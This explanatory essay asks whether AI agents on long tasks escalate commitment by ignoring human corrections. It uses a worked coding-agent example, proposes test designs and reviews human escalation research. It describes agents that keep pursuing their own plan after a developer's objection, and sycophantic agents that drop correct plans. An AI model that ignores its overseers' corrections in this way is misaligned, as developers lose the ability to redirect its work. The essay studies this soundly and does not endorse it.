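# Do long-horizon AI agents fail to update on corrective feedback from humans?

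## What counts as failing to update

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to put more money, time or effort into a course of action after evidence that it is failing. People do it when they keep funding a losing investment or repairing a car they should have sold. Researchers have studied it under that name since Barry Staw's 1976 paper, but whether AI agents do something similar is a newer question. Agents can work on one task for hours, and a person who checks partway through may find that the work has gone wrong and tell the agent so. If the agent carries on anyway, it may be escalating, but it may also have lost the message or be right to continue.

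A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, each piece depending on the text before it. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools. It writes a command, such as one to open a file or run a test, the software around it executes the command, and the result comes back as more text. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines agents in *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. The model's context is the text available to it at a given moment, which consists of the instructions, the user's messages, its own earlier steps and the results of its tools. A trajectory is the full record of steps and results on one task, also called a transcript or trace in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

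In an invented example, an online shop sometimes charges customers twice, and a developer asks a coding agent, which can read, write and run code, to fix the problem. The agent examines the payment software and concludes that the shop sends a payment again when the connection to the bank is slow, so it starts to rewrite the code that resends payments. After 40 steps, with about 20 to go, the developer reads the work so far and writes that the diagnosis is wrong. This is corrective feedback, a message in which a person tells the agent that its answer, plan or action is wrong or should change. The agent could finish the rewrite (plan A), or it could return to a cause it noted early on, that two copies of the billing program sometimes run at once, and add a lock to prevent this (plan B).

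The agent's reply to the developer is weak evidence of whether it has updated, because it can write that the developer is right and then go on editing the same file. Anthropic draws a similar distinction between what an agent reports and the actual result. A booking agent may say it has booked a flight, but the result depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. Judging whether an agent has failed to update on a correction likewise requires checking whether its next steps change and whether they should.

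### The arithmetic of a warning

The rule for continuing is simple. For each option, multiply the chance of success by the value of success, subtract the cost still to come, and take the option with the highest result:

net value = chance of success × value of success − remaining cost

Suppose a working repair is worth 100 steps of the agent's effort. Before the warning, plan A has a 0.6 chance of success and needs 20 more steps, so its net value is 60 − 20 = 40. Plan B has a 0.5 chance and needs 30 steps, so its net value is 50 − 30 = 20. The agent should therefore continue with A.

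These sums leave out the 40 steps the agent has already taken. Counting them would take 40 off both plans' totals, since the agent has taken them whichever plan it follows, and A would still lead by 20. The steps are a sunk cost, meaning that no later choice can recover them. The earlier work can still legitimately affect the choice. It may be why A needs only 20 more steps, and whatever the agent learned from it about the fault belongs in the 0.6. The error is to count the work a second time as a reason to continue it.

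How far the warning should move the 0.6 depends on how well this developer's objections separate bad plans from good ones. Suppose the developer objects to 80% of the plans that would fail and 10% of those that would succeed. Among 100 plans as promising as A, 60 would succeed and 40 would fail, so the developer would object to 6 of the successes and 32 of the failures. Only 6 of those 38 plans would succeed, so the warning should lower A's chance of success from 0.6 to about 0.16.

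Bayes' rule reaches the same figure in one line if one works with odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. New evidence multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which for a yes-or-no test is the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains. For the claim that plan A will fail:

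new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.8 / 0.1) ≈ 5.3

Odds of 5.3 to 1 mean a 0.84 chance of failure, which leaves 0.16 for success.

| | Chance of success | Steps left | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A before the warning | 0.60 | 20 | 40 |
| Plan A after the warning | 0.16 | 20 | −4 |
| Plan B, before and after | 0.50 | 30 | 20 |

So the agent should switch. Plan A is now worse than giving up, which is worth 0. The table assumes that the warning doesn't change the estimate for B. If doubt about the first diagnosis made the second more likely, the agent would have even more reason to switch.

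A warning does not always justify switching from A to B. With these costs, A has the higher net value while its chance of success is above 0.4, and a warning lowers that chance below 0.4 only if its likelihood ratio is above 2.25. If a developer objected to 80% of bad plans but also to 40% of good ones, the ratio would be 2. An objection from that developer would lower A's chance of success to 0.43 and its net value to 23, which is still above B's 20. The agent should therefore lower its estimate and continue with A.

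Nobody gives a working agent these rates, so it is hard to tell from a real trajectory whether the agent updated too little. An experimenter can set them. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then showed them the answer of a fictitious second model and its accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. They also recorded the first model's initial confidence, so they could calculate how confident an ideal reasoner would be after seeing the second answer. Suppose a model is 75% confident in its answer and is told that an adviser with 70% accuracy chose the other one. Its confidence should fall to 56% and it should keep its answer, but an observer who saw only the answer might conclude that it had failed to update.

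Research on how people take advice often uses a cruder measure, the weight of advice, which needs no ideal reasoner:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

In the example from *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, someone guesses that a flight distance is 400 km, is advised that it is 500 km and settles on 450 km, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0 if the estimate doesn't move and 1 if it moves all the way to the advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) points out that the weight can also fall below 0 or above 1, and that it is unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the advice had been 401 km, a final estimate of 410 km would have given a weight of 10.

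The sign is worth keeping, especially for measuring escalation, because a person who becomes more attached to a plan on hearing that it is failing has moved away from the advice. The sleep study uses absolute distances, as advice research commonly does, so a person who moved away from the advice, from 400 down to 350, would score 0.5, the same as someone who moved halfway towards it. The signed formula gives −0.5 for the move away.

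Neither version shows how far an estimate should have moved. If the developer's objection is treated as an estimate that plan A has no chance, the correct move from 0.6 to 0.16 gives the objection a weight of 0.74. For the developer who objects to 40% of good plans, the correct weight is 0.29, so a low weight is not in itself a fault.

### Five reasons for carrying on

If the agent keeps rewriting the same code for the next ten steps after the developer objects, at least five explanations are possible.

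1. **It lost track of the message.** Anthropic describes two ways in which this could happen. Models recall details less accurately as the context grows, an effect called context rot. The context also has a maximum size, so long-running agents rely on compaction: a model summarises the work so far and the agent continues from the summary. A summary that kept the repair plan and dropped the objection would leave the agent with nothing to update on.
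2. **It cannot do what the developer wants.** The agent tries to add the lock, finds that it has no access to the billing server or gets the code wrong, and returns to work that it can do.
3. **It has grounds to think the message wrong.** Perhaps at step 35 it slowed the connection on purpose and watched a double charge appear, so that its estimate for plan A stood at 0.95 when the message came. The same warning then lowers the estimate to 0.70, and plan A is still worth 50.
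4. **Continuing is still the better bet, even if the warning is probably right.** Finishing A and turning to B only if A fails is an option as well. In the original case it is worth about 13, less than going straight to B. With 2 steps left on plan A instead of 20, it would be worth about 31, provided that a failed A leaves B's chances as they were. An agent that took those two steps before changing course would be doing the sensible thing.
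5. **Its earlier work pulls it along.** The message is in view, the agent could act on it and has no good answer to it, and plan B is the better bet. It continues because of the 40 steps already taken, or because the diagnosis was its own.

An agent shows escalation of commitment only when it fails to follow a correction because of the work it has already done. Reasoned disagreement and reasonable risk-taking are not failures. Forgetting the correction and being unable to act on it are failures, but they need different fixes. For example, access to the billing server would help an agent that lacked it, but not one that was escalating.

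### Comparisons that separate the reasons

All five can produce the same ten steps, so a single trajectory rarely shows which one occurred. Unlike a person's memory, an agent's memory of a task is the text in its context, apart from any notes it has saved elsewhere. To help distinguish the five, an experimenter can delete that text, replace it or attribute it to someone else.

The simplest comparison is with a new copy of the agent that receives the current code, the test results, the developer's message and the two plans, but not the 40 steps. If the new copy also finishes plan A, the history is probably not the cause. Either the evidence supports A or the agent cannot carry out B, and directly ordering it to carry out B will show which. If the new copy switches to B where the original did not, something in the history kept the original on A. The comparison is fair only if the new copy receives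 everything the original learned about the fault during the 40 steps, because otherwise the original may have stayed with A because it knew more.

Kumaran and colleagues built a small version of this. Before asking a model for its final answer, they either showed it its first answer or replaced that answer with "xx". This let them compare the same model on the same question with and without its earlier choice in view. Researchers can't quite do this with people, because people remember their answers. However, the model's earlier work here was one letter in reply to one question, which is much less than 40 steps of editing.

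A fresh context removes both the failed work and most of the text, so an experimenter can't use it to tell whether the agent was pulled by its earlier work or was forgetting. To separate the two, the experimenter needs a neutral history, which is a record of the same length and form that does not pursue the failing path. In the shop's case, this might be 40 steps of reading and testing unrelated parts of the software, followed by the same two plans and the same message. If the agent still overlooks the message, it has a problem with length.

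Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, show how closely one can match the two. Their agents search small collections of invented documents for the answer to a question such as which organisation the curator of a fictional event founded. Four linked documents lead to the answer, and another chain leads nowhere. The researchers fill the context with ten fabricated steps along the useless chain, which makes a dead-end history, or with ten steps through irrelevant documents from the same collection. Both histories list three results per search, and their lengths differ by at most 5%. The agent then has the same 12 tool calls to spend in either case, so the failed work does not leave it with a smaller budget. A switch occurs when one of its own searches brings up mostly documents that serve the productive route. Let p₀, p_N and p_D be the shares of trials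 with a switch after no history, a neutral history and a dead-end history. Then:

p₀ − p_D = (p₀ − p_N) + (p_N − p_D)

The first bracket is the effect of having any history of that length, and the second is the effect of what the failed work contains. A difference in the second bracket doesn't identify the cause, because failed work can hold an agent back but also gives it names to search for next, which is an ordinary use of information. Nobody corrects the agent in this set-up, so it isolates the influence of earlier work without showing whether that influence continues after a warning.

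Human research on escalation has paid particular attention to who chose the failing option. The corresponding control for a model keeps the work the same but attributes it to someone else. Xiao and Yu turn the ten steps into short notes and introduce them either as the agent's own work so far or as a previous assistant's notes. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) similarly presents the same moral judgement as the model's own, the user's or another AI's. *Who Flips?* (2026) gives the model an argument against its current answer, either with no author named or as something the model wrote in an earlier session. If ownership adds weight, the model should change its answer more often when the argument is presented as its own, so the effect cannot be mistaken for a general reluctance to change.

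Varying whether failed work is attributed to the agent or to someone else tests only part of escalation. An agent might treat both kinds of work the same and still stay on a failing path because so much of its context is about that path. Labeling work as the agent's own is also a weak way to create ownership, because reading that label is different from having done the work.

The remaining case is disagreement on good grounds, and testing for it requires a mix of right and wrong warnings. In its advice on testing agents, Anthropic recommends including both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not. If every warning in a test is right, an agent that drops its plan at the first objection gets a perfect score. Such an agent may be showing sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user whether or not the user is right. Of the developer's 38 objections, 6 were to good plans,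 and this agent would have abandoned all 6. A test should therefore report how often the agent switches after right warnings and how often it switches after wrong ones. An agent with good grounds for its disagreements will carry on mostly when the warning is wrong. If it carries on equally often after both kinds of warning, it is not distinguishing between them, whatever reasons it writes down. The test is fair only if the agent can find out from the code or the test results which warnings are right.

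## Staw's experiment and the explanations for escalation

Research on escalation of commitment began with an experiment in which Staw (1976, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*) tested whether it matters who chose a failing investment. He gave 240 undergraduate business students a case in which a fictional company invests in one of its divisions, sees the results and then has more money to invest.

### The experiment

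The case opens in 1967 at the A & S Company, where profits have been falling for years. The participant plays a senior financial executive who must give all of an extra $10 million for research and development to one of two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products. The participant sees about ten years of sales and earnings, but the two divisions look much alike. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reprints the figures with later dates. Annual earnings fall from $15.3 million to a loss of $0.8 million at Industrial Products, and from $14.4 million to a loss of $0.6 million at Consumer Products.

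The case then moves to 1972, when the company has another $20 million for research and development. This time the participant can split the money between the divisions in any proportion. Staw randomly assigned half the participants to read that, over the five years in between, the division that got the $10 million had returned to profit while the other had declined further. The other half read the reverse. In the reprinted figures, the recovering division earns $1.3 million in the last year, while the declining one loses money every year, about $15 million in all.

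Staw also varied who had made the first investment. In the high-responsibility condition, participants chose a division in 1967 and then divided the $20 million in 1972. In the low-responsibility condition, they made only the 1972 decision and read that another executive had made the earlier one. Crossing the two kinds of responsibility with the two kinds of result gives four groups. Their average investments in the division that had received the first $10 million, out of a possible $20 million, were:

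| Who made the first investment | After good results | After bad results |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | $9.2 million | $13.0 million |
| Another executive | $8.4 million | $9.4 million |

Three of the groups gave the division a little less than half of the money. The fourth group, which had chosen the division and then learned that it was failing, gave it 65%.

The most important result is the interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the other. Bad results raised investment by $3.8 million among people who had made the first choice, but by only $1.0 million among people who hadn't. Equivalently, having made the choice added $3.6 million after bad results and only $0.8 million after good ones. This suggests that people weren't simply fonder of the division they had chosen, since fondness should have raised investment by about the same amount whatever the results.

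The $3.6 million gap between the two groups in the right-hand column is better evidence of escalation than the fact that a failing division got more money than a successful one. An executive might reasonably think that a struggling division needs the research money more. But both groups in that column read the same bad results, so need alone can't explain the gap between them.

### Defending the earlier choice

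Staw's explanation was self-justification. People want to believe that they make sensible decisions, and they want others to believe it too. Withdrawing money from a division they chose would mean admitting a mistake, while investing more leaves open the chance that the choice will turn out well. People who inherited the investment can withdraw money without admitting a mistake, because someone else made the original choice.

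If this is right, pressure to look competent should make escalation worse. Fox and Staw (1979) tested this by giving some participants the role of an administrator whose job was insecure and whose policy had met resistance. These "trapped administrators" were more committed to their earlier course than other participants were. Escalating could even be in their own interest, since a manager who will lose their job when a project closes has a reason to keep it open that the company doesn't share.

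Comparing people who chose a project with people who inherited it is difficult because the two groups differ in their preferences as well as their responsibility. Wallis and Wallis explain this in *Descriptive Asymmetries In Evaluative vs Non-Evaluative Framing of The Dollar Auction*, following an objection by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2009). Everyone who chose Consumer Products in 1967 presumably thought it was the better division. Among people told that a predecessor chose it, perhaps half would have picked Industrial Products. The people who inherited the choice would then invest less in Consumer Products on average, even if nobody cared about looking foolish.

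If people simply preferred the division they chose, that should also show up after good results, where Staw found only a small difference. But people may read bad news more charitably when it concerns something they prefer. They might blame a poor year on the market rather than the division. That biased reading would produce Staw's pattern even if they weren't trying to defend their reputation.

*Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996) tested 257 undergraduates to see whether escalation requires a choice, responsibility for the outcome and bad results. Responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation, but it could occur without them, so self-justification cannot be the whole explanation.

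### Money already spent

The sunk-cost explanation emphasizes the money spent rather than who decided to spend it. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, argue that people continue because stopping would make the earlier spending look like a waste. They tested this in a theatre and with written scenarios.

For the theatre experiment, the researchers sold season tickets at Ohio University to the first 60 people who came to buy one. Buyers paid the full $15 or received a discount of $2 or $7, in a random order set in advance. The researchers dropped six people who bought as couples, since couples decide together whether to go, and used colour-coded ticket stubs to count attendance. Once people have their tickets, the price is a sunk cost and should not affect how many plays they see.

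Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.1 tickets on average, compared with 3.3 in each discount group. Over the last five, the differences were no longer significant. The experiment is well known because it involved real purchases and lasted for months, but its evidence is fairly weak. A $7 discount reduced attendance no more than a $2 discount did, even though it left people with a much smaller sunk cost. Arkes and Blumer also used one-tailed tests, which detect a difference only in the predicted direction. With two-tailed tests, their results would not have been significant at the usual threshold.

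The best-known scenario produced a much larger effect. Participants imagined running an airline company that had spent $10 million on a plane that radar could not detect. When the project was 90% complete, a competitor started selling a faster, more economical plane that radar also could not detect. 
Of 48 participants, 41 (85%) said they would invest the last 10% of the research funds to finish their own plane. Other participants read about the same competitor, but their company had not started a plane and was considering whether to spend its last $1 million on one. Only 10 of 60 (17%) said yes.

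Arkes and Blumer realized that a $1 million plane might sound like a worse product than a $10 million one, so they repeated the second version with a $10 million plane. Again, 10 of 60 said yes. But the groups still differed in how much they had left to spend, which has nothing to do with sunk costs. The first group could get a finished plane for about another $1 million, while the new group would have to pay the full $10 million. A fairer comparison would offer someone a nearly finished plane for $1 million when another company had paid for the earlier work.

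Arkes and Blumer also asked two other groups to rate the plane's chance of financial success from 0 to 100. People whose company had already invested gave an average of 41, and the others gave 34. So people who continue may have become more optimistic about the project, and may not realize they are wasting money. The experiment can't show whether the optimism leads them to continue or helps them excuse continuing.

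To test the idea about waste more directly, Arkes and Blumer asked participants to imagine owning a printing company and being offered a bankrupt competitor's press for $10,000. The press was 50% faster than their own. When the company had just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, 77% bought the press, but only 53% did when it had just spent that money on a press of its own. The proportional improvement was the same in both cases, but in the second the competitor's press made the recent purchase look wasteful. The fear of waste made people spend less, which a general liking for investment would not explain.

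The results on ownership are more mixed. When Arkes and Blumer described the airline as somebody else's company, 64% of participants still wanted to finish the plane, while only 5% wanted to start one. The share who wanted to finish was lower than the 85% for "your" company, but the effect was still large for people with no past decision to defend.

A scenario about ski trips shows how hard it can be to identify sunk-cost reasoning. Participants imagined having paid $100 for a trip to Michigan and $50 for a trip to Wisconsin on the same weekend. They were told to expect more enjoyment from Wisconsin, but 54% chose Michigan. When the trips were prizes instead, 51% still chose Michigan. Arkes and Blumer treat this as a failure to show that personal involvement matters. It also suggests that many people chose the more expensive trip for some reason other than having paid for it.

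### Trying to recover a loss

Whyte (1986), in *Escalating Commitment to a Course of Action*, explained escalation using prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. His explanation doesn't depend on guilt or reputation. According to prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and they tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains and accept it when choosing between losses. A manager whose project has failed so far may see only losses, and gamble on breaking even.

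An example shows how much the reference point matters. Suppose a gain of x million dollars is worth √x to a manager and a loss of x million is worth −2√x, so a loss counts twice as much as an equal gain. The project has already lost $10 million. Spending another $10 million gives it an even chance of recovering everything; otherwise that money is lost too.

If the manager counts from before the project began, stopping means a certain loss of 10, and continuing means a final loss of either 0 or 20:

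stop: −2√10 ≈ −6.3

continue: ½ × 0 + ½ × (−2√20) ≈ −4.5

The manager continues. If the manager accepts that the first $10 million is gone and counts from today, stopping is worth 0, and continuing means gaining or losing 10:

continue: ½ × √10 + ½ × (−2√10) ≈ −1.6

The manager stops because the starting point has changed, even though the gamble is the same. Counting from before the project, this manager would continue with any chance of recovery above 29%, although in money alone continuing pays only above 50%.

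Davis and Bobko (1986) provide some experimental support for the idea that responsibility for a decision increases commitment to it only when people see themselves as facing a loss. When they described the results of an earlier decision in positive terms, being responsible for that decision had no effect on whether people continued with it.

However, loss framing alone does not easily explain Staw's results. People who inherited the failing division read the same earnings as people who had chosen it, yet they invested only $1.0 million more than people who read good results. Whyte's explanation fits if responsibility changes the point from which people measure losses: those who made the first investment measure from 1967, and those who have just arrived measure from 1972.

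### Being close to the end

In the radar-blank plane scenario, the company that had spent the most money had also almost finished. In *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*, Conlon and Garland (1993) varied the money spent and the degree of completion independently. A project can have used 90% of its budget and be only 10% complete, or have used 10% and be 90% complete. If sunk costs drive people to continue, they should favour the first project. Conlon and Garland found that people were much more willing to fund projects near completion, and that the amount already spent had little effect.

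This is partly sensible, because a project that is nearly finished usually needs less money to complete. That is why two remaining steps on the payment repair could be worth taking when 20 were not. But a low remaining cost is a good reason to continue only if the finished product is worth having. The airline in Arkes and Blumer's scenario would complete a plane that was slower and more expensive to run than its competitor's. People may want to finish it because finishing has become a goal in itself, whether or not the plane can make money.

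This result also weakens the case for the sunk-cost explanation. Many studies that seem to show the influence of past spending give participants a well-advanced project, so they may be measuring the desire to finish.

### When persistence is reasonable

Bowen (1987), in *The Escalation Phenomenon Reconsidered*, asked whether the people in these experiments were making a mistake. The results they received were often ambiguous. Five bad years might mean that a research programme has failed, or that it needs more time. A person who invests again may be facing a dilemma and want to give the plan a proper chance before abandoning it.

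Staw's case is open to this criticism. It gives each division's total sales and earnings, but the executive needs to know how much the next dollar of research would earn there. If the declining division had a faulty product that $5 million would fix, and the recovering one had no good use for more money, the declining division would be the better investment despite its losses. Participants can't tell from the case whether this is so, and Armstrong and colleagues conclude that they could rationally justify investing in either division.

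In one of Armstrong and colleagues' own experiments with the case, 61% of participants said afterwards that they would have liked more information. Participants' reasons for how they divided the money seemed sensible to the researchers. Many wanted to spread the risk, or to avoid an abrupt change until they knew more.

Bowen's argument implies that people should stop when the feedback becomes clear, and there is evidence that they do. McCain (1986) found that escalation occurred at first but stopped after repeated bad results. Garland, Sandefur and Rogers (1990) studied decisions about oil exploration, where each dry well is evidence against drilling another nearby. They found that people reduced their commitment, or de-escalated, as the dry wells accumulated, even though each one added to the sunk cost.

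Ambiguity may allow people to keep investing, but it does not fully explain escalation. In Staw's experiment, people who had chosen the failing division invested more than people who had inherited it, even though both groups received equally ambiguous results. Something else must explain that difference.

Brockner (1992), in *The Escalation of Commitment to a Failing Course of Action*, reviewed this dispute and argued against choosing a single explanation. He accepted that people consider how likely further investment is to succeed and what success would be worth, as Bowen assumed, but he thought the need to justify an earlier decision also influences them. He found it more useful to ask when each influence is stronger. Self-justification might be strong just after a public failure, for example, and weak when a new manager reviews an old project.

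Two decades later, Sleesman, Conlon, McNamara and Miles (2012) combined the results of the research in a meta-analysis, *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, which found some support for most of the explanations. Escalation was greater when people were personally responsible for the first decision, when the failure threatened their ego, when they had sunk more money or time into the project and when the project was closer to completion. It was also greater when people had stated a preference for the original option, which fits the objection by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, and when the decision was more uncertain, which fits Bowen's objection.

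Information about other uses for the money was associated with less escalation. So was seeking out more information, although people who do so may be more careful in the first place. Resistance from others and the prospect of being evaluated by them had little effect. The weak result for evaluation counts against the idea that people escalate mainly to save face in front of others, but they may still do so to protect their opinion of themselves.

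If journals are more willing to publish experiments that find escalation, a meta-analysis will overestimate the effect. That would make new replications of the original experiments especially important.

### Attempts to repeat the results

Several attempts to reproduce Staw's result have failed. Singer and Singer (1986) repeated the condition in which he had found the most escalation, where participants had chosen the failing division themselves. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the 96 participants gave that division 46% of the money on average, compared with 65% in Staw's experiment.

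Armstrong and colleagues then obtained the original case from Staw and adapted it to marketing, with participants investing in advertising or product design instead of research. Some versions gave results for five quarters instead of five years. Across seven comparisons with 365 people, participants gave their original choice 54% of the money after bad results and 55% after good ones. In Staw's experiment, the figures were 65% and 46%.

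In the separate comparisons, the failing division was ahead by 11 percentage points in one and behind by 9 in two others. Some groups had only 11 to 15 people, so differences of that size could easily arise by chance. The experiments cast doubt on the idea that people generally put more into failing projects than successful ones, but they did not test whether responsibility makes a difference, because every participant had made the first choice.

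Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in the *Economics and Business Review*, tested Staw's finding by translating his case into Polish and analysing answers from 365 people, about 50% more than in the original. Participants invested more in the successful division, whoever had chosen it. Responsibility had no detectable effect, and neither did the combination of responsibility and bad results (p = 0.70), which was central to Staw's finding. Białek and colleagues describe the preference for the successful division as consistent with Staw, but Staw's participants gave more to the failing one.

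Staw asked participants in the high-responsibility condition to explain their first choice briefly. Białek and colleagues left this out because explaining a choice might make people remember it better, but it might also make them feel committed to it. They also ran the study online, where participants may have felt less responsible than students who wrote their names on the case papers. These differences could explain the failure to replicate, but if they do, the responsibility effect is more fragile than its place in the literature suggests.

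Other results are mixed. Białek and colleagues mention an experiment by Pedell, Rötzel and Seethamraju (2017) in which German participants escalated and Chinese participants did not. A catalogue of replications of Staw's study classes an experiment by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) as mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, reports partial support for Staw's findings on responsibility. Together, these studies make it likely that responsibility sometimes increases investment in a failing project, but they give little reason to expect an effect as large as Staw's.

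The sunk-cost effect has replicated somewhat better. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, gave more than 6,000 people a scenario much like one that Arkes and Blumer discuss, in which someone has a ticket to a football game on a freezing day. People were more inclined to go if they had paid for the ticket than if it had been free. The difference was small, about 0.3 standard deviations.

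Evidence also comes from choices with real consequences. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people earn a lottery by working at a task, then offered to exchange it for one that was plainly better. While 77% accepted, 23% kept the lottery they had earned. The researchers estimate that the endowment effect, the tendency of some people to value a thing more just because they own it, explains only about a third of this result.

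*Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* repeated three studies from a 1996 paper by Arkes on the aversion to waste, and two of the three replicated. However, Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) found that participants showed the sunk-cost effect in hypothetical scenarios but reversed it when they made actual decisions, where those who had invested more became less likely to continue. Evidence from written scenarios, such as the radar-blank plane, may therefore be a poor guide to what people do.

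### What each explanation requires

Self-justification requires something like a self-image, because the person has to connect an earlier decision with themselves and would have to find it unpleasant to have been wrong. The main evidence for self-justification is the responsibility effect, which is also the result researchers have had the most trouble reproducing.

The desire to avoid waste is harder to classify. Arkes and Blumer describe it as a desire not to appear wasteful, which suggests a concern for reputation. Yet most of their participants wanted to finish a plane that belonged to a company they had nothing to do with. Olivola (2018) found that people also take account of what others have spent. In one scenario, people were more willing to keep eating a bland cake if someone else had put time and money into it. A person with no reputation at stake could do this by following a general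 rule, such as not letting expensive work go to waste.

The remaining explanations can work from a record of what has happened. Closeness to completion requires only information about how much is done and how much is left. Loss framing needs a starting point, which a list of past expenses can provide, and a tendency to take risks to avoid losses. Biased reading of the evidence needs reasons in favour of the plan, which may also be in the record because people and agents often write down why they chose a plan. Bowen's reasonable persistence needs only unclear results.

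An agent's context is a record of this kind. After 40 steps of work on the wrong repair, it contains the original diagnosis, the arguments for it and a two-thirds-complete task list. A model could therefore stay with a failing plan for some of the same reasons as a person, even if it has no self-image to protect. If self-justification were the cause instead, the 40 steps would have less influence on the model when an experimenter attributed them to another agent.

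Even if attributing the earlier decision to the model affected escalation, that would not prove that the model has a self-image. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025), which ran Staw's case on a language model, points out that models may pick up human biases from their training text. That text includes many examples of people defending their own decisions. A model could learn to do the same whenever its context describes a decision as its own, much as it can write a convincing apology without feeling sorry.

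## How people treat warnings, and what gets them to stop

Participants in Staw's experiment saw the bad news in a table of earnings, but nobody told them that they had backed the wrong division. A correction comes from a person, and the decision-maker may trust that person, resent them or think them unqualified. Keil and Robey (1999) coined the term "deaf effect" for a decision-maker's failure to act on a clear warning from someone else. They interviewed auditors, whose job is to check an organization's work, about software projects that had gone wrong. The auditors complained that managers had ignored their warnings or, in the worst cases, fired them for speaking up.

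### Who brings the warning

*The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (Cuellar, Keil and Johnson, 2006) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants played a decision-maker who hears from an auditor that a software project is in trouble. The researchers varied how credible the auditor was. Participants thought the report more relevant when the auditor was more credible, and those who thought it more relevant were more willing to stop the project. The auditor's gender also affected how relevant the report seemed.

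Only credibility was randomly assigned, so the link between relevance and stopping could run in either direction. Someone who has already decided to carry on may call a report irrelevant to justify ignoring it.

*A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response* (Cuellar, 2007) describes another experiment, in which 105 undergraduates each played a project leader whose managers wanted to put a new system into use. Each had just received a report of serious problems with the system and could either go ahead or delay it for more testing. The experiment varied the messenger's credibility and whether reporting problems was part of the messenger's job, and both factors affected how relevant the report seemed. *The role of a bad news reporter in information technology project escalation* (2014) similarly found that people ignored bad news from someone who lacked credibility or whose job did not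 include reporting it.

*An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting* (Cuellar, 2009) found, in three laboratory experiments and a case study, that people tended to dismiss a warning when they doubted the messenger and thought failure unlikely. They were more likely to dismiss it if they overestimated their control or saw the organization as highly political. Politics may matter because a warning in such an organization can look like an attempt to gain an advantage in a dispute.

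None of this explains why managers ignore internal auditors, who usually know what they are talking about and whose job is to report problems. Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur (2016), in *Collaborative Partner or Opponent*, studied the relationship between the messenger and the person being warned. In two experiments, participants who saw the messenger as a partner found the warning more relevant, thought the project riskier and were less willing to continue. The relationship mattered less when the researchers described the outcomes as losses instead of gains, and more when participants felt they had a lot of control over the project.

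A later replication, *Does the Organization Power through Top Management Support help Internal Auditors*, reprints the case. Participants play a senior vice president at an insurance company who has inherited PENSION-VIEW, a project that would let citizens look up all their pension information in one place. The company expects to gain €60 million if it is the first to offer this. Then Mr. Johnson from internal audit finds serious problems and recommends changing course. Some participants read that he has a long history of helping project teams manage risks and is a "TRUSTED PARTNER". Others read that he has a long history of exposing project teams and embarrassing their leaders, and is an "OPPONENT WHO IS NOT TO BE TRUSTED".

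The researchers gave the case to 93 accounting students in Belgium and got 78 usable answers. Participants were much less willing to continue when Mr. Johnson was a partner, by about 0.8 standard deviations (converted from a standardized regression coefficient of −0.41). For comparison, having paid for the football ticket made a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations in the large replication by Klein and colleagues.

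The experiment also varied whether the company's executive board backed its auditors. On average, this made no difference. Strong backing made people more likely to listen to an opponent but seemed to make them less likely to listen to a partner. With only about 20 people in each of the four groups, the drop for partners could easily be due to chance.

The participant inherits PENSION-VIEW, so these results do not depend on the participant having chosen the project. People can ignore a warning about a failing plan even when they have no decision of their own to defend.

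Discounting a warning from an opponent can also be reasonable. If Mr. Johnson wants to embarrass project leaders, he may object to good projects as well as bad ones, which would make his warning weaker evidence, like the warning from the developer who objected to many good plans. Participants who ignored an opponent may have reasoned this way. To show that they were wrong, an experimenter would have to tell them that the partner and the opponent had equally good records of spotting failing projects.

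The replication is also limited because every participant received the warning. It compares two messengers but can't show how much either one influenced people. Research on advice measures that influence directly.

### How far advice moves people

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) asked people to estimate the dates of historical events, showed them an adviser's estimate and let them revise their own. On average, participants moved about 30% of the way towards the adviser's estimate. They gave more weight to better advisers, but still favoured their own first estimates.

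If the adviser is as accurate as the participant and their errors are independent, the best weight is 0.5. Let σ² be the average squared error of each estimate alone. A final estimate that gives the advice a weight of w has an average squared error of:

(1 − w)²σ² + w²σ²

Suppose a person's estimate and the advice they receive have independent errors, each with mean zero and variance σ². If the person ignores the advice, their expected squared error is σ². Giving the advice a weight of 0.5 reduces that error to 0.5σ², and a weight of 0.3 reduces it to 0.58σ². People who move 30% of the way toward the advice therefore get most of the available benefit, a 42% reduction out of a possible 50%.

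Underweighting can do far more harm when the choice is between two plans. Suppose the agent in the shop treats the developer's objection as an estimate that plan A has no chance, and gives it a weight of 0.3. Plan A's chance of success falls from 0.6 to 0.42, so its net value is 42 − 20 = 22. This is still slightly higher than plan B's 20, so the agent continues with plan A when it should have switched.

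Yaniv and Kleinberger's participants had put only a moment's thought into their first guesses, yet they still underweighted the advice. If someone pays too little attention to a warning about a long project, the ordinary discounting of advice may explain some or all of it. To attribute it to escalation, a researcher needs to show that people discount the warning more when they have already put more work into the project.

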